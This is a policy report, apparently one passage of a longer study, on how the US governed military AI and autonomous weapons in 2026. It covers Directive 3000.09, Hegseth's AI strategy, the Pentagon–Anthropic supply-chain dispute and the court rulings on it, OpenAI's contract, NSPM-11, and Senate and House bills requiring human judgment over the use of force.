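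After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped giving even that much information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes several months of unsuccessful attempts to learn more. Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, said there were always conversations about different systems but would not discuss any of them. In August 2023, a Pentagon expert on autonomy said that the process had started but that the details were "not unclassified". In September, a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. When DefenseScoop later asked whether silence was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add. Bajak also got no answer in November.

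Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic concluded from limited information that the review requirement had apparently never been used. The August remark makes that uncertain, since a process that has started may or may not have led to a decision. The Pentagon appears to have published no count since then of the weapons it has approved or rejected, or of the waivers the Deputy Secretary has granted.

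Some members of Congress may know more. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* mentions a yearly report on approvals and deployments that the Pentagon must send to the defence committees. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a later provision on notifying those committees of waivers.

The Pentagon has good reason to keep the contents of a review secret. A review that explained when a drone might mistake a bus for a rocket launcher would help an enemy disguise its launchers as buses. A yearly total of reviews would reveal much less. It could still reveal something if it rose from zero to one just after the Army bought a well-known drone, but the Pentagon could combine the totals for several years. DefenseScoop received no explicit reason why the totals were withheld.

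Support functions have no comparable record, secret or public, because the senior review does not cover them. The official who accepts the risk of an automated fuel depot signs a document that covers accidents but does not address whether anyone at the depot could still work the pumps.

### Could anyone else do the checking?

The Pentagon's defenders can reasonably argue that nobody outside is better placed to judge its weapons. Its testers know how a sensor performs in dust or under jamming, its lawyers know the rules of engagement, and its commanders know what they would use the weapon for. Much of the evidence is classified, and some of it belongs to companies that do not want competitors to see it. A judge or a campaign group would have trouble understanding the test results.

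Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that the senior review mostly restates requirements that every weapon must already meet. A weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its ordinary legal review anyway. He cites the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980 and can engage incoming missiles automatically. It needs no senior review, and he thinks existing checks are enough for such weapons. He also argues that the senior review helps the military adopt autonomy, because soldiers are more likely to trust a weapon that has passed it.

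This is a good case for having insiders do the technical work, and Phalanx is a fair example of their success. But a gun that shoots at missiles over open water has a much easier task than a drone that looks for vehicles near a town. Horowitz acknowledges this when he says autonomy is easier to imagine in "cleaner" surroundings. Decades of experience with Phalanx do not show that the same reviewers can handle such a drone, especially when the software changes every few weeks.

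The government can also grant access to people outside the Pentagon. GAO's auditors, who don't work for the Pentagon, learned about the council's missed meetings and empty posts and published both. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that even basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon adopts, and how safe they are, are often hidden from Congress as well as the public. Congress has members and staff with security clearances, so secrecy alone doesn't justify withholding those facts from them.

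Wood and Hamilton would place advisers inside defence firms, and these advisers might well catch mistakes early. But the proposal is meant to work "without adding oversight or overhead", and a firm could ignore advice it disliked until the formal review, so the advisers would not be independent inspectors.

Internal rules can influence people even when nobody enforces them. Horowitz recalls that many officials believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, which it never did, and that some senior leaders still refer to a requirement for a human in the loop. In the CNN report, a Pentagon statement said that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such words. These mistakes have probably made officials more cautious than the text requires, which might please supporters of human control. But that caution could disappear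 once somebody explained the rule to the officials, as Horowitz wants the Pentagon to do.

The inspections of nuclear units suggest that military inspectors can enforce a rule on human presence when they have one. An inspector who visited an automated warehouse could review its safety records and test its off switch. If the warehouse had no staff left, the inspector could report that too, but could not call it a violation under the Pentagon's AI rules.

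## How easily can a government change its own rules?

One official can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by signing a new version, and the Pentagon does not have to consult the public first. But the Pentagon has fully revised the directive only once since 2012, and that revision kept the human judgment standard. Pressure for change grew in 2026. In January the Secretary of Defense created a board that could waive internal rules to speed up AI adoption. A few weeks later he blacklisted a supplier that wanted limits on autonomous weapons. In June the President ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the update was apparently three months overdue by early December.

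### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out his approach to AI in a memo of 9 January 2026. The Pentagon issued three memos that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In Hegseth's memo, the Department of War (2026) committed to becoming an "AI-first" force "from front to back". Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He asked for monthly reports on how fast projects were moving, and warned that exercises that made little use of AI could lose funding.

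The Secretary also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, but he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, an official who wanted two more months of testing would have to argue against the Secretary's stated policy.

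Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and listed testing and evaluation among the barriers.

Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement, so the memo, read literally, would let the board waive any part of it, including the human judgment standard. That standard stays in force even when the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review. Hegseth may not have intended this. The obstacles he named were mostly about data sharing, permission to run software on networks, testing, contracts and hiring. But his list ended with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and an impatient official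 could argue that the directive is one of them. There is no public evidence that the board has waived any part of the directive.

The board cannot waive statutes, including the laws on depot repairs and on hiring contractors as guards. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is also non-statutory, since it is in a Pentagon manual, but nothing suggests that Hegseth wanted the board to change or waive it.

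The memo also addressed usage policies, in which AI companies list what customers may not do with their models. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. He told the chief AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the order implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

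The term "lawful" covers more uses than the Pentagon's current policy allows. For example, fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review might violate the directive but no statute or treaty. If the Pentagon dropped the review requirement, a contract with the new language would allow the company's AI in such a weapon, and the company would have no say.

### Anthropic's two limits

One company, Anthropic, already had a contract that worked differently. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous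 warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

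Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email for three months with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, about autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare mainly because, he wrote, Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

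Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The court noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

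Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he issued formal designations under two procurement laws. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

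The Pentagon had a fair argument that it should decide, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander in battle cannot wait for a supplier's permission. In a declaration to the court, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but having to ask for an exception could itself cause difficulty. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said his company had never objected to a particular operation.

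Anthropic also had a fair argument. It had trained and tested the model, so it was well placed to know where the model failed. A customer that dislikes a manufacturer's terms can buy from someone else. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told judges in May that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The terms were meant to do this for autonomous weapons, and they did. Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after senior review, whereas Anthropic's contract ruled out any use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's assurance that law and its own policy were enough also depended on that policy not changing. Fourteen weeks after Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered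 the Pentagon to update the policy.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have required keeping a person in a support function, so Claude could have ordered all of the Army's spare parts without violating either limit. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare largely because Claude was not reliable enough. A more reliable model would weaken that objection, just as better automation weakens the case for a second crew member on a train.

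### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the designations rested on separate laws. According to its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about the Pentagon's national security systems, while the D.C. case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a more general procurement law (Anthropic, 2026).

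The government soon described the ban more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The court nonetheless issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

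Judge Rita Lin gave her final judgment in California on 27 August, largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth's designation was arbitrary and went beyond what the law allowed. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo. By the time she ruled, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only remaining reason.

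The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its information systems posed a national security risk. CCIA, an association of technology companies, called the decision "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objecting that more kinds of behaviour could now make a supplier a risk and that contractors could not be sure which.

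After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's judgment still blocked the wider measures. Neither ruling was necessarily final. Axios expected the government to appeal in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering its options after the D.C. decision. Other parts of the government had meanwhile kept working with the company. Lin's judgment cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

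A supplier's contract is one of the few restraints on military AI that the Pentagon cannot rewrite alone, but the Pentagon can let the contract end and hire a competitor. Judge Lin, who ruled strongly for Anthropic, still wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The directive in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to several conditions. OpenAI said its own red lines included a ban on using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it had told the government Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

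The contract gives the date of the current version of Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence on testing. That sentence requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to go through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. The sentence on human control has no date. It prohibits using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

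A dated reference to the directive would matter if the Pentagon loosened it. If a new version no longer required realistic tests before a drone went into service, OpenAI could point to the 2023 text and insist on those tests for any drone that used its models. OpenAI would have more trouble insisting on human control, because an undated reference to "Department policy" could easily mean whatever the policy is at the time.

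OpenAI disagrees, saying that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not lower the standard. The published wording supports this for testing, where the reference is dated. The reference for human control has no date, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the drafters left it out deliberately, so later changes would apply. But OpenAI published only the language it considered relevant, so another clause may settle the question.

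Even if the version were fixed, the sentence might not prohibit much, because the 2023 directive requires human judgment rather than "human control".

OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That may be true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but CSIS describes software that could choose targets from a server and send drones to attack them. A cloud service might do that well, leaving OpenAI's safety software and staff as the main barriers.

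One phrase in the contract extends beyond weapons. The Pentagon may not use the AI to take over "other high-stakes decisions" that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same laws and policies. This could include a support function if a rule already requires a person to approve it. Few rules do, so the contract would not stop OpenAI's models from dispatching supply trucks or managing a base's electricity.

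### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a role in national security. The White House organised its policy around four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should adjust commercial and open-source AI to their needs, and build their own where that would not work.
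- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or "ideological bias".

Under the assurance pillar, companies may not disable, degrade or materially change military AI without the government's approval. This is a sensible precaution, since a base should not lose its water supply because a software company has come to oppose a war. But the rule also stops a company from withdrawing a model over safety concerns, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out. It may affect OpenAI too, because the company says it can update its own safety software. OpenAI would presumably need approval before making an update that blocked requests the Pentagon used to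 make.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days. The text does not mention usage limits, so it is unclear whether a company would violate the policy merely by asking for one in negotiations, but a company that does a lot of business with the government might avoid asking because of the risk.

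The Pentagon must update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the four pillars. NSPM-11 does not mention the human judgment standard, so the Secretary could keep, strengthen or remove that standard and still comply, provided that commanders remained accountable.

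Under its final section, NSPM-11 creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Presidents routinely include such a clause in their orders. It means that nobody could sue under the memorandum to challenge a weak update, or the lack of one.

Some reaction was favourable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* presented the memorandum as a way to give troops the best AI while keeping clear lines of responsibility. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also approved, and Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical staff.

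Two former officials gave more mixed assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, saw more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He thought another update was reasonable because the technology was moving so fast, and that it might make the directive easier for the public to understand. But he doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy based on accountability. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum required speed and safeguards together. But he found that it left open the question behind the Anthropic dispute, which was whether companies, the executive, courts or Congress should set the limits on military AI.

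Critics focused on enforcement. EPIC thought the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found the language on accountability strong but its enforcement "thin", because no office has to report on whether agencies respect civil liberties. This criticism seems right to me, since the provisions on adoption come with deadlines and named officials, while those on accountability mostly repeat that commanders are responsible.

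### The overdue update

Tan described the new directive as pending in late July, and the September deadline seems to have passed without one. The Pentagon might have issued it without publishing it, but that would break with its practice, since it published both earlier versions.

The Pentagon does not seem to have named the drafters either. Horowitz's policy office did the work in 2022 and 2023. In June 2026 Senator Gallego sent copies of his letter about the update to Michael and to Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Gallego presumably thought they had influence over the update, but that is weak evidence that either was writing it. If Michael were leading the drafting, it would matter because he is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board and is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development.

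Outsiders had no draft of the update and could only guess at its contents. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, said the update might radically change the American approach. Small Wars Journal expected a milder change, perhaps looser requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and a continued human role in lethal ones.

Gallego worried that a rushed update could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. An enemy might even provoke such an accident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy might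 be out of date within six months.

Rounds's point supports a yearly review. The directive does not clearly address targeting software or AI agents, and waiting until 2033 to fix that would be unwise. But frequent revision causes problems for weapons that take years to build. A missile that enters development in 2027 and reaches troops in 2031 could pass its two senior reviews under quite different rules. Each yearly review of the directive also gives officials who dislike a safeguard another chance to remove it. Under the older ten-year rule, they would usually have had to start a revision themselves.

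While the update was late, Hegseth began a much larger reorganisation. On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target start date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead it, and it is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command needs legislation from Congress. But in a memo of 30 November, its planners noted that if Congress did not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They did not specify which authorities. The update to the directive may be waiting for decisions about this command, though nobody has publicly given that as the reason.

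### The record since 2012

The Department of Defense issued a numbered change to *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in May 2017, which updated the directive's references to other Pentagon rules and kept the human judgment standard.

| Date | Document | Signed by | Effect on the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 November 2012 | First Directive 3000.09 | Ashton Carter, Deputy Secretary | Created the human judgment standard and the senior review |
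| 25 January 2023 | Reissued directive | Kathleen Hicks, Deputy Secretary | Kept both, clarified the procedure, tightened some rules and loosened others |
| 9 January 2026 | AI strategy | Pete Hegseth, Secretary | Left the text alone but created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Donald Trump, President | Ordered an update and yearly reviews, without mentioning human judgment |

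The directive has been more stable than its legal status would suggest. It was issued under Obama and stayed in force through Trump's first term. The Biden administration updated it but left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news article. By comparison, Biden's rules for AI in national security systems lasted less than 20 months.

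The directive has probably lasted partly because its human judgment standard is so flexible. It bans no weapon, so a Secretary who wants more autonomy can usually have it without changing the text. By contrast, a rule that required two people at the controls of every fuel depot would cost money every year, which would give each new Secretary a reason to reconsider it. The directive's long life is therefore poor evidence that a stricter internal rule would last.

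The Pentagon could delete the human judgment standard from its directive at any time, without asking for comments or giving reasons. The proposed train crew rule had more protection, because a court would not let the railroad agency drop it without answering commenters. Congress could object, and some members want to put parts of the directive into law, but until they succeed, the executive branch decides whether to keep the standard.

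### Speed outside combat

Hegseth's strategy extended beyond weapons. Two of its seven leading projects were for "enterprise" work, meaning the Pentagon's administration. GenAI.mil is meant to give all three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a method for quickly introducing AI agents into office work. Hegseth also wanted faster progress in advanced manufacturing, and told the whole department to redesign its processes as if today's AI had been available when they were created.

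An official who followed that instruction at a supply depot would first ask what the AI could do, and add people only where it fell short. A human-operation mandate would instead begin with the jobs that people must keep.

The push had reached some sensitive office work by the autumn. In October the Pentagon launched a trial of AI to help manage classified and other sensitive information, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported. The memo that started the trial said outdated procedures had caused "dysfunction" that endangered the Pentagon's mission. The September instruction on AI-written code also favoured speed, though it kept human approval for the most dangerous changes.

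To change the rules on autonomous weapons, officials must formally rewrite a directive, and the attempt to do so in 2026 drew attention from senators, journalists and lawyers. For most support functions, the Pentagon has no rule on human presence that it would need to repeal. A commander who automates a warehouse needs money and a safety assessment, and the public may never hear about it.

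## Have legislatures or treaties made the rules binding?

Congress has passed three provisions about Directive 3000.09, which require the Pentagon to report information but do not require a person to take part in any military task. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the human judgment standard into law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December. In November, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

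Almost all of the laws, bills and United Nations texts on military autonomy concern weapons. None would clearly keep people involved in supply, arms production or the running of bases.

### Three duties to report

Congress largely left the directive alone for its first eleven years. It then began to add duties through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Congressional Research Service lists three:

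- Section 251 of the act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, describe the change and explain the reasons for it.
- Section 1066 of the act for fiscal 2025 requires a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems" every year through 2029.
- Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

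If a Secretary deleted the human judgment standard on 1 March, designers could ignore it from that day. The Secretary would comply with Section 251 by explaining the change to the committees by the end of the month, even if they found the explanation unconvincing. To restore the standard, Congress would have to pass a law, which the President could veto. If a statute required human judgment, the Secretary would have to persuade Congress to change the law before dropping the standard.

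Reporting still has some value. An official who must explain a waiver to the committees may think harder before granting it, and the committees can restrict money or write a stricter rule into the next year's act. Some members of Congress should also learn from the yearly report which weapons the Pentagon has approved, even though the public does not. If the Pentagon had quietly issued its overdue update to the directive in September, the committees should have heard by the end of October.

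These duties have the same limits as the directive, so they would not require a Secretary to report removing every worker from the Army's fuel depots.

### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026 and approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Arms Control Today reported that the bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, which requires designers to make judgment possible, but the bill would also require people to exercise it.

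The committee added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had proposed this requirement in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), and the committee adopted substantial parts of that bill.

According to Arms Control Today, the committee's text would require weapons to:

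- allow operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the targets they select and the logic behind the selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The committee's text is stricter than the directive, which does not require that people be able to stop every weapon after launch. Under the directive, the Army could field the loitering munition that searches a box on a map for rocket launchers, even with no abort button, if senior officials approved. Under the committee's text, an operator would need some way to call it off, and investigators could later check why it had attacked a particular vehicle. But the text requires only a weapon that "allows" supervision, so the munition could still fly with nobody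 watching it.

The committee would also put the senior review into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is much firmer than the 2024 statement that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a further ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

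The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and its Republican majority accepted the new rules into the base text, so the bill is not hostile to autonomous weapons. The committee also gave much of the testing to the director of operational test and evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

### Would the bill bind a future Secretary?

If Congress passed the committee's text, no Secretary could remove the human judgment standard by signing a new directive. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive the standard either, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override the update President Trump ordered in June. The Pentagon could still update its directive, but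 could not set a weaker standard than the statute's.

The Secretary would still have considerable freedom, because someone has to decide what "appropriate" means. The committee's text largely tracks a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which shows how hard the word is to define. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate to high risk. The levels classify weapons by danger but do not specify what a commander has to do differently with a Level 2 weapon.

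The Coons–Reed bill also changes the review in several ways. The committee may have altered some of these details.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons–Reed bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First review | Three officials, before formal development | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, before prototyping or formal development |
| Second review | Three officials, before fielding | The same under secretary, after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
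| How long approval lasts | No fixed period | Three years |
| Supervised defensive weapons | Exempt from the review, but not from the human judgment standard | Exempt from both, but not from the ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment |
| Waiver | The Deputy Secretary may waive the review for an urgent military need | The under secretary may waive an updated legal review because of a conflict or a compelling national interest |
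| Weapons that nobody continuously monitors | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if the Secretary finds them safer than monitored ones and no defence committee objects within 30 days |

Some of these changes would make the review stricter. Prototypes would need approval for the first time, and weapons would need a new review every three years. Weapons exempt under the directive would also need review unless the bill exempted them too. But the bill relies heavily on one official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a post Emil Michael held in 2026.

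The provision on unmonitored weapons would give Congress its most direct role, because a committee could object before the Pentagon used such a weapon. But a court might strike it down. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and a committee has an even weaker claim to that power.

### Could it apply to a supply depot?

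The Coons–Reed bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, and some of its wording seems written for office or supply software. The bill places AI in Level 2 if it uses data protected by privacy laws, or if its failure would "severely affect" the Pentagon's ability to carry out the mission the AI supports. A program that orders all of an army's spare parts could meet the second condition.

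The bill would require designers to ensure that human operators "retain a means for human intervention" so that they can switch off AI that misbehaves. For the parts-ordering program, this would be a modest improvement on the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which does not specify who must be able to switch a system off.

But the drafters also copied the directive's exclusions for unarmed platforms and for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The bill therefore excludes a driverless supply truck, and probably software that runs a base's power grid by itself. The parts-ordering program is harder to classify. If it only recommends orders to a clerk, it may not count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and the bill might apply. If it places the orders itself, it looks like an autonomous system that is not a weapon, so the exclusion probably applies.

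The drafters probably did not intend this, since most of the questions in their review are about attacks. One is whether the system accounts for risks to people who are not targets. Even on the broadest reading, the bill would let the Army run the depot without a clerk as long as somebody could turn the software off.

### Other bills in Congress

Several Democrats introduced their own proposals in June. U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would require accountable individuals for each weapon system that uses AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It also mentions AI that recommends "courses of action", but only in support of decisions about using force, so a plan for which warehouse should restock first would not normally qualify.

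In July, two House Democrats and a Republican announced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would also make any use of force involving AI-enabled systems "subject to human command responsibility", wording that appears to cover targeting software that Directive 3000.09 may miss. The bill would exempt missile defence.

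The House bill's rule on verifying targets would require the military to keep the ability to check targets without AI, at least for a while. Supporters of human-operation mandates also want power plants and depots to keep a way of working without AI, but the bill would preserve only target checking.

Even there, it would depend on what counts as a good source. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a missile strike in the war with Iran that hit a school and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blamed old information in the Maven targeting system. The school had once been part of a military compound. An officer who checked the target by hand against the same records would have repeated the mistake, but a recent photograph might have prevented it.

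### The arguments over a statute

Supporters mainly argue that someone must be accountable for deaths. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the United States could be "legally and ethically exposed" if autonomous weapons killed civilians and no human had clearly made the decision. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final defence bill.

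There are both military and humanitarian arguments against strict limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has cut communications. Requiring that an operator always be able to stop them would remove much of that advantage. Officials have also argued that rivals may force the United States to build such weapons. In a 2018 paper, the government argued that automated targeting could be more accurate and so kill fewer civilians.

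The humanitarian argument is a fair objection to a ban, but not a strong one to the Senate text, which allows accurate autonomous weapons and mainly requires that people be able to supervise and stop them. The argument about communications is harder to answer, because an enemy with a jammer could defeat a munition that returns or shuts down when it loses contact.

Some critics think the text is too weak. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets as well as launching the weapons, but the committee did not include that. The text's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democrats' bills.

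### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) describes disputes over health care, aid to Ukraine and carrying firearms on bases, but mentions no counterpart to the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons. House leaders also attached a contested bill on voter eligibility, which made a compromise with the Senate harder.

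In the Senate, an attempt to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats were objecting to the war with Iran and the growth in spending, not to anything about AI, and Kelly himself had voted against the bill in committee for similar reasons. The committee's Republican chairman blamed the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2026).

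The Senate had taken no further steps by 1 September, according to the legislative news service Legis1. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the bill by its Senate number, and neither a compromise text nor a final law appears to have followed by early December. That is late but not unusual. The Congressional Research Service calculates that since fiscal 1977 Congress has finished these acts an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November.

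This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Negotiators for the two chambers can keep, rewrite or drop the Senate's provisions in any deal they reach before then. Until Congress passes some version, its only binding rules on Directive 3000.09 are the three duties to report.

### Treaty talks in Geneva

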